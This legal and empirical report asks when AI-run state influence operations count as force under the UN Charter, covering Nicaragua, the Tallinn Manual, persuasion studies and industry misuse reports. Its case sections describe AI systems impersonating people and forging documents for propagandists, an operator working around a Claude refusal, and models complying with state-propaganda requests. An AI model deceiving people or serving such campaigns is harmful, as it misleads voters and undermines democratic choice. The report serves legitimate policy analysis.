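# When AI-driven influence operations count as use of force under international law

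## The legal thresholds and what each one permits

Governments have long tried to sway people in other countries with leaflets, foreign-language radio, planted newspaper articles and, later, fake social media accounts. They and their contractors now use artificial intelligence (AI) for the same work. No treaty deals specifically with AI-driven influence operations between states, so a targeted government has to fit the operation into older legal categories, which judges and diplomats worked out with soldiers, arms shipments and naval mines in mind. Four of those categories describe breaches of international law: violation of sovereignty, prohibited intervention, use of force and armed attack.

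The category of an operation determines how the target may lawfully respond. A state that has suffered an armed attack may reply with military force, and its allies may join in, whereas a state that has suffered nothing worse than unwelcome persuasion may protest or expel an ambassador. If the target classes an operation too high and replies with force, it may commit a more serious breach than the operation itself. If it classes the operation too low, it gives up remedies that the law allows. Alliance obligations also depend on the category, since NATO's members promise to assist one another in the event of "an armed attack". *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that this term has no universally accepted definition for cyberattacks.

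### What an influence operation is

An influence operation is an organised effort, open or hidden, by or for a state to change what people in another country believe or do. This includes operations run by contractors and other proxies, and operations that aim mainly to make people act, for instance by withdrawing all their money from the bank, rather than to change their opinions.

Hacking means entering or disrupting a computer system without permission. An influence operation doesn't require this, because it works on the person who reads or listens. The two often go together, as when a state steals a politician's emails and publishes them before an election, and the theft and the publication then raise separate legal questions. Espionage differs from influence because a spy takes information out of the target country rather than putting it in. Open diplomacy is the closest to an influence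 operation, but in diplomacy a government speaks in its own name and mainly to other governments. An ambassador's article in a local newspaper is a borderline case. Under the definition above it counts as an influence operation, though an ordinary and lawful one, since the term doesn't imply wrongdoing.

The Congressional Research Service sets out the American scholar Michael Schmitt's criteria for judging cyber operations. Schmitt presumes that an act is legitimate unless international law forbids it. On his account, it is generally accepted that the law on the use of force does not prohibit propaganda, psychological warfare or espionage. But a campaign that involves no force may still break other rules of international law, by violating sovereignty or amounting to a prohibited intervention.

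### The thresholds in rising order

- Lawful influence is persuasion that breaks no rule of international law, and the targeted state may answer it with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats.
- A violation of sovereignty is a breach, on the view of most states that have spoken, in which one state infringes another's territory or interferes with its governmental functions, with no need for coercion; it opens the way to countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law excuses because they answer another state's breach.
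- A prohibited intervention is coercive interference in a state's reserved domain, the matters that international law leaves each state free to decide, such as its political system, and it too permits countermeasures.
- A use of force is conduct that breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which most lawyers read as covering armed force or something with comparable scale and effects; on the majority view the victim may still take only countermeasures, and these may not involve force.
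- An armed attack is, on the majority view, the gravest form of the use of force, and it gives the victim a right of self-defence, by armed force if necessary, under Article 51 of the Charter.

The permitted responses change sharply at only two of the five steps. The victim state may take countermeasures once the operation breaches a rule of international law, and it may use armed force only at the top step. Between those two, classifying the operation as an intervention instead of a mere violation of sovereignty gives the state no new type of response. It does affect how much the state may do, since countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. It also makes the state's claim more secure, because governments disagree about the sovereignty step.

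NATO members disagree about two of these thresholds, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press account of a 2026 paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu that surveys the allies' published views. The first disagreement is over sovereignty. Most allies treat it as a rule that a state can breach, while the British government regards it as only a principle that guides conduct, a view the United States partly shares. If an operation interfered with governmental functions without coercion, a British legal adviser would therefore find no breach, but colleagues in most allied capitals would find one. The second disagreement is over self-defence. The United States does not separate the use of force from armed attack, so in its view any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. Most other allies treat armed attack as a higher threshold,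 so a state may suffer a use of force without being entitled to use force in return.

Two further rules apply at every threshold. A state is responsible only for conduct that is legally attributable to it, and it cannot avoid responsibility by working through proxies or contractors. A state may also respond to an online operation with a measure that doesn't involve computers. Separately from these thresholds, states may invoke a narrow plea of necessity when they face a grave and imminent peril.

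An operation that meets a higher threshold does not necessarily meet the lower ones. Intervention depends on coercion, while force depends on the operation's scale and effects, so a lawyer has to test an operation against each rule separately. Allied governments judge force by its effects rather than the means used, and a lie written by AI faces the same tests as one written by an intelligence officer.

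### Where the rules come from

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars members from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Article 51, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The Charter does not define "force" or "armed attack". The articles' different wording is the main textual reason for thinking that there are two thresholds.

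The UN Charter has no article that expressly forbids one state to intervene in another's affairs. Article 2(7) limits intervention in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but it applies only to the United Nations itself. The prohibition between states comes from customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a general practice because they regard it as legally binding. Those who accept that sovereignty is a rule also base it on customary law.

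The leading judgment on these thresholds is *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, decided in June 1986 by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government, and over attacks on Nicaraguan ports. When the United States accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, it had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every treaty party affected by the decision was before the Court. El Salvador, which the United States claimed to be defending, would have been affected and was not before the Court. The judges therefore could not apply the UN Charter as a treaty and had to decide what customary international law required.

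In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on each duty separately. It found that the United States had breached the duty not to intervene by training, arming and financing the contras, the duty not to use force by attacking ports and a naval base, and the duty to respect Nicaragua's sovereignty by sending aircraft over its territory. Laying mines in Nicaraguan waters breached all three duties, as well as the duty not to interrupt peaceful maritime commerce. Each finding passed by twelve votes to three. An ICJ judgment formally binds only the parties, but governments and lawyers treat the Court's statements of customary international law as highly authoritative, and this judgment's separation of the three duties still shapes how they argue.

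In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice considered a Spanish-language manual on psychological operations in guerrilla war, which the United States produced in 1983 and gave to contra forces. The Court found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to general principles of humanitarian law by producing and distributing the manual, but it found no basis for attributing any such acts to the United States. The finding concerns advice to fighters about how to behave, so it is weak authority on operations that persuade a whole population.

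For newer questions, the best evidence is often a national position, a government's published statement of how it thinks international law applies to cyber operations. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, puts the number of states with such a position at only 37, compared with 193 UN members. NATO countries make up a large share of the 37. ComplexDiscovery reports that Kasper and Veersalu counted 17 allies with their own positions in early 2026, and ten more that had spoken only through a joint European Union declaration of November 2024. Joint declarations add to the number of states that have stated a view, but a "majority view" in this field usually means a majority of those states. Kasper and Veersalu add that a state's silence on a point does not signal agreement.

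The legal weight of these statements is unsettled. Rain Liivoja, an Australian law professor, discusses the question in connection with the law of armed conflict in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), and argues that, at a minimum, national positions help in interpreting treaties and count as evidence of what states believe the law to be, which is one of the two elements of customary international law. Governments wrote their positions mainly with hacking in mind, and the recurring examples in the allied texts are damaged infrastructure, downed aircraft and cyber tampering with elections. An operation made of words alone fits those examples loosely, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

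The United Nations seems unlikely to produce clearer rules soon. Its working group on state conduct in cyberspace finished in July 2025, and Wired-Gov's *UN Norms* (2026) reports that the group's final report added little that was new. States have set up a permanent mechanism to continue the talks.

### The Tallinn Manual

Because governments have left so much open, their legal advisers rely on the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by independent experts of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Jensen (2018), in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, links the manual's origin to the spread of malicious cyber activity, including a major incident in Estonia in 2007. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, convened the experts.

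Twenty scholars and practitioners spent three years on the first edition, the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which appeared in 2013 with 95 rules. It covered the most severe operations, those that amount to force or take place in war. The second edition, known as 2.0, followed in 2017 with nineteen authors and 154 rules. Schmitt directed it and Liis Vihul was managing editor. According to the CCDCOE, it added the everyday incidents that fall below the threshold of force, so it is the more useful edition for anyone dealing with influence operations. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* describes a consultation meeting where legal advisers from more than 35 states could comment.

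The Manual is not law, however. As the CCDCOE stresses, the second edition gives only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) notes that only states can settle the grey zones authoritatively, through their actions and declarations. Still, governments use the Manual as a reference point. Liivoja reports that Ukraine's recent position on when a cyber operation counts as an "attack" in wartime (a different concept from the armed attack of Article 51) falls between the view of the Manual's majority and a broader one.

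The experts included in the rule only the position they all shared, that an attack is an operation reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. They disagreed about whether disabling a system without physical damage is enough. The book records such disagreements in its commentary, so a reader who cites only the rule can miss the dispute that matters.

A third edition of the Manual is in preparation, again with Schmitt as director. The CCDCOE launched it in 2021 as a five-year project and invited experts around the world to suggest changes. In a statement published by the University of Reading, Schmitt said the Manual had to be revised because states were now taking public positions on the law. A February 2022 timetable in the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023) set aside 2024 and 2025 for consulting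 states, 2026 for finishing the manuscript and 2027 for publication.

Work on the third edition has continued since then. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced a contribution on the peaceful settlement of disputes (*Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025). Just Security's author profile *Marko Milanovic*, which dates from after November 2025, lists him as co-general editor of the "ongoing" project. In mid-November 2026 the CCDCOE's home page still showed no third edition among its recent publications. The 2017 text therefore remains current, and parts of it are older than most of the national positions that governments now compare with it.

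### Two test cases

The thresholds are hard to judge in the abstract, so this section applies each rule to two invented cases. Both involve AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. State A carried out the operation in each case, though State B might find that hard to prove.

In the persuasion case, State A's AI agents pose as citizens of State B and change the result of a referendum there by talking privately with three million voters.

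In the market case, State A's agents spread fabricated evidence that State B's largest bank is insolvent, without hacking any computers. This causes a run on the bank, and State B's stock market falls by 20%.

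## What AI-driven influence operations can do

The effects are assumed in both hypothetical cases, but a real government would have to show them, because the test for force depends on an operation's scale and effects. Researchers can now measure fairly precisely how much an AI system shifts one person's opinion in one conversation, and AI companies have published detailed accounts of how operators use their models. Neither kind of evidence shows how many votes a campaign changed.

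### How an operation runs

Much of the recent detail comes from a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Governments and state media ran some of them, and private firms sold others to clients. A few were purely domestic and raise no legal question between states, but they used much the same methods.

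AI can help plan influence operations. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used Claude to write doctrine manuals and campaign plans and to build databases of targets. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. In Malaysia, operators linked to an Istanbul technology company used census data and millions of voter records to target divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Leaked files suggest similar work in China. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the Chinese company GoLaxy seems to use generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to guests on a Lawfare podcast, the company's "Smart Propaganda System" collects millions of data points a day and builds psychological profiles.

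The operators then need fake personas to spread their messages. The Malaysian platform managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X, and its software made each account look like an ordinary user's for a while before using it in an operation. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake local news sites, which published articles under the names of invented journalists. More than 250 fake commenters, many with AI-generated faces, promoted the articles.

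AI does the largest share of the work in producing content. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. In Bangladesh, one person used a script to have Claude generate fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts. Operators also forge documents. Anthropic found fake defence ministry communications from the Central African Republic, and *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a Russian operation in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Creating the false evidence of insolvency in the market case would take no more skill.

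Commercial models refuse some of these requests. Claude would not name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, so the operator switched to anonymous sources. A refusal matters less when the operator can use another model that complies. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. The share of responses that neither repeated nor strengthened the claim ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Operators do move between suppliers. Anthropic exposed one operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traced to an actor OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier.

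Distributing content is harder than generating it. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that operators who can generate content will still struggle if they have no credible way of putting it in front of people. Some operators use outlets that already have an audience. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, for example, used Claude to prepare daily material for the station Radio Lengo Songo. Chatbots may offer another way to reach people. The Moscow-based Pravda network, with some 150 web domains, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Quelle and colleagues, and some analysts suspect that the aim was to contaminate AI training data and chatbot answers. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, notes that chatbots occasionally link to sites that belong to foreign operations.

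In the persuasion case, State A's agents would have to hold private conversations with three million people. Such conversations used to require one human operator for every few targets. Anthropic describes a network aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK whose operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran.

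Finally, operators measure their results and adjust the campaign. The Malaysian dashboards tracked likes and views, and let users set how many artificial views each post or person would receive. Someone requested a million for the prime minister's account. In the Central African Republic, the operator had Claude score articles by the station's staff and recommend whom to dismiss. These tools measure output and attention, but an operator who fakes views learns little from counting them. People still decide the campaign's purpose. In Kenya, for instance, the operator had set the core messages before asking Claude for batches of 50 posts.

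### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI and political opinion. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5.

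GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point, which suggests that detailed psychological profiles like GoLaxy's may be less useful than they sound. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

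The researchers also trained a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, by having a second model pick the most persuasive of several replies. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial system. A state could therefore run persuasive agents on its own computers, where no AI company would see them.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), discusses this study alongside one by Lin and colleagues in the same journal. Lin's team had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and by more among people who had initially opposed that candidate. *Scientific American* reports larger effects among about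 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland.

The team's Massachusetts experiment is the most relevant to a referendum. The AI argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and moved opinion by at least ten points. Voters probably hold less firm views on such a measure than on a famous candidate. Their views may also be less firm than on a national question important enough for a foreign state to interfere, so the Massachusetts figure could overstate what State A would achieve.

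Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This agrees with the *Science* study on tailoring but not on interaction. The *Science* study is the better guide for now because it found the advantage of dialogue with two different models and in a very large sample.

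The strongest 2026 evidence compares AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human or AI, which brings the design close to the persuasion case. AI beat every group of human persuaders:

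| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with the different groups of human persuaders. The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when researchers limited them to short messages at human speed. Under those limits, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so a hostile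 state would lose little persuasive power by lying.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested action as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The sums were small, but the result matters for the market case, where State A wants people to act quickly and does not need a lasting change in their beliefs.

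### From a paid conversation to an electorate

These effects shrink with time. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the remaining share in Lin's study at about a third. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the opinion experiments to rate their views again five to ten months later, and 2,782 did. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders and the effect on donations were no longer distinguishable from zero. An operation that talks to voters in the last two weeks before an election would lose less of its effect than one that starts a year ahead. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that properly.

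A bigger obstacle is getting people to talk at all. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers in the 2026 study paid them about £12 an hour. Talking to three million voters for 14 minutes each would take 700,000 hours, or a year's work for about 350 full-time employees. State A could avoid hiring that many people by running thousands of AI agents in parallel, but each voter would still have to spend 14 minutes with a stranger who wants to discuss politics. Platforms also check identities and remove fake accounts, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect those barriers to rise.

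A participant in an experiment hears one persuader, while a voter in a referendum also hears rival campaigns, family arguments and news. Participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it is hard to say whether a covert AI would be more or less persuasive. People may lower their guard with someone they believe is a fellow citizen, or they may leave the chat. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

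A shift in opinion also doesn't translate directly into votes. A rise of 1.9 points in average agreement could mean that many people moved slightly and none changed sides, or that a few reversed their view completely. The outcome of a referendum depends on the share of voters who switch sides. If State A's agents reach *n* voters, a net share *s* of them switch sides, and *V* people vote, the winning margin changes by 2*ns*/*V*. The factor of two arises because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other.

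Suppose that 20 million people vote in State B, including all three million whom the agents reached. If a net 2% of those three million (60,000 people) switch sides, the margin moves by 0.6 percentage points. If 10% switch, it moves by three points. Both rates are assumptions, since no experiment has measured switching in a secret ballot after a covert AI conversation. At the lower rate, State A could reverse only a very close referendum, and it would need real conversations with 15% of voters to do so.

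### What observed campaigns achieved

Nobody has reported an operation on anything like that scale. Anthropic uses the six-category Breakout Scale to describe how far a campaign spread. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table gives Anthropic's assessment of eight of its nine cases.

| Campaign | Known output or network | Category |
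|---|---|---|
| Russian operation, Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram posts and local news | 4 |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Posts on several platforms in at least six languages | 3 |
| Operation for officials of the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Fake news for a Bangladeshi opposition party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
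| French agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | 2 |
| Election platform, Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Network aligned with the MEK | Impersonation, AI-generated spokespeople and the group's own media | 2 |
| Political posts, Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |

The ninth case involved staff and contractors of Russian state media, who used Claude to do the work of a news desk. The published items that Anthropic could match to Claude's output ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was broadcast. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found that most content drew little or no authentic engagement, and that campaigns got their widest real reach through state-controlled broadcasters. The French network's thousands of articles show that high volume does not guarantee an audience, although Anthropic stopped that campaign before it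 could build one.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two campaigns that it rated 4 and 5 out of 6, its first reports of high-impact campaigns, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). The Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors, and real media outlets published nearly 100 of them under false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The Russian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", set up a research centre in Latin America with real employees who did not know whom they worked for.

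AI played a modest part in Dark Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be its employees' own research. The campaign with OpenAI's highest rating relied on a front organisation, which is an old technique, and the widest reach in Anthropic's cases similarly came from radio and television.

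That pattern supports the sceptical reading, which DiResta (2026) summarises for Lawfare in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*: generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but it remains in question whether those campaigns influence public opinion. On the other reading, the published cases understate the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI see only the operators they catch using their models, often before a campaign has found an audience, and a service that runs its own model appears in neither company's reports. In addition, most of the campaigns spread articles and posts, whereas the large effects found in experiments came from conversation.

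Both readings can be right, but about different kinds of campaign. The evidence up to late 2026 gives a government no good reason to assume that a network of fake accounts has changed voters' minds, however many articles the network publishes. There is much less evidence about campaigns of private conversations, because investigators have documented so few. A low score on the Breakout Scale would not show that such a campaign had failed to change minds, because the scale measures how widely content spreads in public, and three million separate chats might barely register.

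### Why an effect on a vote is so hard to prove

To show that State A changed the result, State B must compare the actual vote with the vote that would have taken place without the operation, which nobody can observe. Experimenters estimate such outcomes with a randomly assigned control group, which a covert campaign seldom has. Investigators could compare voters the agents reached with voters they did not, but the two groups would have differed from the start, because the agents would have looked for receptive people and only some of those people would have replied.

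The secret ballot makes it harder to establish whether an operation changed votes. Investigators can ask people how they voted and why, but they cannot check the answers, and few people can say reliably which of a hundred messages influenced them. Opinion polls are too imprecise to detect the 0.6-point change in the example above, since a poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about three percentage points in either direction. Other events in the same weeks, such as a television debate or a scandal, might also explain a change of that size just as well.

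A narrow result makes it more plausible that State A's operation decided the vote, because fewer voters had to switch. But the weather or a single speech could also have decided a very close vote, and State B would still have to show that the operation changed enough votes.

State A might hold the best evidence, especially if its agents tried different arguments on randomly chosen voters and tracked the answers, but State B should treat captured records with care. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes Russian operatives who used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. Anthropic could not verify the millions of views on the Malaysian dashboards because the operators' own tools had produced the figures. Complete transcripts would prove whom the agents contacted and what they said,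 but not whether they changed anyone's vote.

Cause and effect are easier to show in the market case. Prices and withdrawals are timestamped, so investigators can compare them with the time a false story appeared, and false news has moved markets before. In a case of mass persuasion, State B could probably prove what the agents did and how many people they reached, but it could only estimate how many votes they changed. That may be enough for some purposes. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024 without calculating how many votes the suspected manipulation had moved. But a legal claim based on the changed result would require proof that the operation changed it, which the persuasion case assumes.

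## What counts as force

Even if State B could prove that State A's agents reversed the result of its referendum, it would still have to show that talking to voters was "force" under the UN Charter. This question matters most under the American view, which allows self-defence against any unlawful force.

### Article 2(4) and armed force

Article 2(4) requires UN members to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force", in particular against the "territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Lawyers often call this prohibition peremptory, which means states cannot agree to set it aside.

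According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, an entry in a public database of national positions and legal commentary, the prevailing view limits "force" to armed force and to operations with comparable scale and effects. The Charter's wording supports this view. In the preamble the members undertake that "armed force shall not be used, save in the common interest", and Article 44 uses "force" alone in a passage that plainly concerns military action. The delegates who drafted the Charter in 1945 also rejected a proposal to include economic coercion, and the states that negotiated the General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations again declined to count political or economic pressure as force. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie disagreed with the prevailing view, arguing in 1963 that the Charter's prohibition covers some force that is not armed.

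### Instrument, target or effects

If "force" means military force, lawyers need a way to assess methods that the UN Charter's drafters never saw. The Cyber Law Toolkit, following the scholar Marco Roscini, distinguishes three approaches.

An instrument-based approach defines force by the means used. If force requires a weapon in the ordinary sense, a computer program could never qualify, even if it brought down an airliner. This approach therefore excludes the cases that worry governments most.

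A target-based approach treats an operation as force when it targets critical national infrastructure, such as the power grid. This includes too much, because a spy who reads an electricity company's emails has the same target as a saboteur who blacks out a city. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* concludes that espionage is not force, however deeply the spy intrudes.

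An effects-based approach compares the consequences of an operation with those of a conventional attack. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of national positions, found that every state that had addressed the question used consequences to judge whether an operation was force. Estonia considers the target as well as the effects, giving as its example of force an operation against critical infrastructure that causes serious damage, injury or death.

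The effects-based approach prevailed partly because it treats similar harms alike and needs no amendment to the UN Charter. It was also familiar to lawyers, who already accepted that a state can use force by releasing a nerve agent or a disease, although neither involves an explosion. Under this approach, an influence operation can count as force even if it uses only words, but the target state has to identify an effect that resembles the effect of a weapon.

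### What the International Court of Justice decided

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is the usual authority for applying the UN Charter's provisions on force to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". The Tallinn experts unanimously accepted this as customary law, and Germany, Sweden and Poland, among others, rely on it in their national positions.

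The sentence settles less than lawyers sometimes suggest. After this opinion, State A cannot defend itself by pointing out that it used a language model instead of a missile. But the sentence covers only conduct that already counts as a use of force, so it doesn't help decide whether three million conversations count as one.

The Nicaragua judgment helps more, because the International Court of Justice had to classify a range of hostile acts. The Court readily found that the mining and the attacks on ports were uses of force. American help for the contras was harder to classify. The Court relied on the 1970 Declaration, which forbids states from organising or encouraging armed bands to enter another state, or taking part in civil strife there that involves a threat or use of force. It held that arming and training the contras "can certainly be said to involve the threat or use of force".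 The "mere supply of funds" did not, although it was undoubtedly an intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. The Court was also not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near the border amounted to a threat or use of force.

A state can therefore use force without attacking anyone itself. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that the Court treated arming and training the contras as force in themselves, and did not require the contras' own attacks to be legally attributable to the United States. The Court said little about why funding them was not force. A plausible explanation is that weapons and training are more closely tied to violence, since they are useful mainly for fighting, while money can pay for anything. The Tallinn experts drew a similar distinction for cyber operations. They concluded that giving a group malware and teaching it to attack a state would be force, but that merely funding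 politically motivated hackers would not. The French government went further than the Court in 2019, when it stated that even financing people to carry out cyberattacks against France could be a use of force.

This line is awkward for State B. The United States paid for an armed movement that was trying to bring down a government, and the payments were not force. State A's agents helped nobody to fight. (A lie that got people killed would raise a different question.)

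Nicaragua is also the source of the phrase "scale and effects", though the judges used it for armed attack, to distinguish an armed band's attack from a "mere frontier incident". The Tallinn experts applied the test to the lower threshold, use of force, reasoning that every armed attack is also a use of force. No state has objected to this, according to Schmitt and Pakkam, and NATO included the test in its doctrine for cyberspace operations in 2020.

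### Rule 69 and its eight factors

The experts' definition, Rule 69 in the 2017 edition of the Manual, classes a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. The comparison is both quantitative (scale) and qualitative (effects). The definition was Rule 11 in the 2013 edition, and Schmitt and Pakkam confirm that the 2017 group of experts adopted the 2013 group's rules and commentary on force "with no substantive change".

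The rule works well when the operation has an obvious conventional counterpart, as when hackers make two trains collide. Injuring or killing people, or damaging or destroying objects, is on the experts' view unambiguously force. For anything else the rule is close to circular, because it defines force by reference to other things that are force. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* therefore adds eight factors, which the experts developed from an article that Schmitt published in 1999:

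- Severity: how much harm the operation does to people, property and critical national interests.
- Immediacy: how soon the consequences appear.
- Directness: how short the chain of causes is between the act and the harm.
- Invasiveness: how far the operation intrudes into the target state or its protected systems.
- Measurability: how precisely a government can identify and count the effects.
- Military character: how closely the operation is connected with military activity.
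- State involvement: how close the link is between the state and the operation.
- Presumptive legality: whether international law generally leaves acts of this kind unprohibited, in which case states are less likely to call them force.

The experts offered these factors as a forecast of what governments will consider when deciding what to call an operation, and were explicit that the factors are not legal criteria. Only severity can settle the matter alone. The list is open, and a government might add the political climate, the attacker's record or the nature of the target.

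Denmark endorsed all eight factors in 2023, while acknowledging that few states had done so publicly. Norway's list is nearly the same, and Germany names severity, immediacy, the degree of intrusion, and the operation's organisation and coordination. Schmitt, who devised the original list, and Pakkam concede that governments pick and choose among the factors and that there is no agreed method for applying them. A legal adviser who works through all eight can make an informed guess about how other states will react, which is still useful because no court has ruled on cyber operations.

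### The experts on psychological operations

The commentary in the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* contains one sentence directly about psychological operations. It states that non-destructive ones "intended solely to undermine confidence in a government or economy" are not uses of force.

The wording covers only operations that destroy nothing and are intended solely to undermine confidence in a government. State A's purpose was to win a referendum, and its agents might have left voters' confidence in their government unchanged or even raised it. A lawyer for State B could therefore fairly argue that the sentence does not describe this case.

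The lawyer would gain little, because just before this the experts wrote more broadly that, whatever force may be, it is not "mere economic or political coercion", and that cyber operations analogous to such coercion are "definitely" not force. They did not think manipulating voters was lawful, and elsewhere in the commentary they treat spreading false news to sway opinion on the eve of an election as a possible prohibited intervention. Academic work has developed in the same direction. *Information Operations and the Question of Illegitimate Interference under International Law* (Lahmann, 2020) assesses how scholars have responded to operations against other countries' democratic decisions, and the rules in question are non-intervention, respect for sovereignty and self-determination.

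### What governments accept without physical damage

Governments' statements carry more weight than the experts' opinions. The governments in the table agree that an operation with physical effects like those of a bomb is force, but they disagree about operations that cause no physical damage.

| Government | View of operations without physical damage |
|---|---|
| United States (2020, 2021) | Concentrates on death, injury and destruction of the kind a missile, bomb or mine would cause |
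| Israel (2020) | Requires expected physical damage, injury or death, but may re-examine this as practice develops |
| Italy (2021) | Calls the inclusion of mere loss of function controversial, though open to justification |
| Netherlands (2019) | Does not rule out force where the financial or economic impact is very serious |
| Denmark (2023) | Does not rule out economic or political coercion, for example where a financial system malfunctions |
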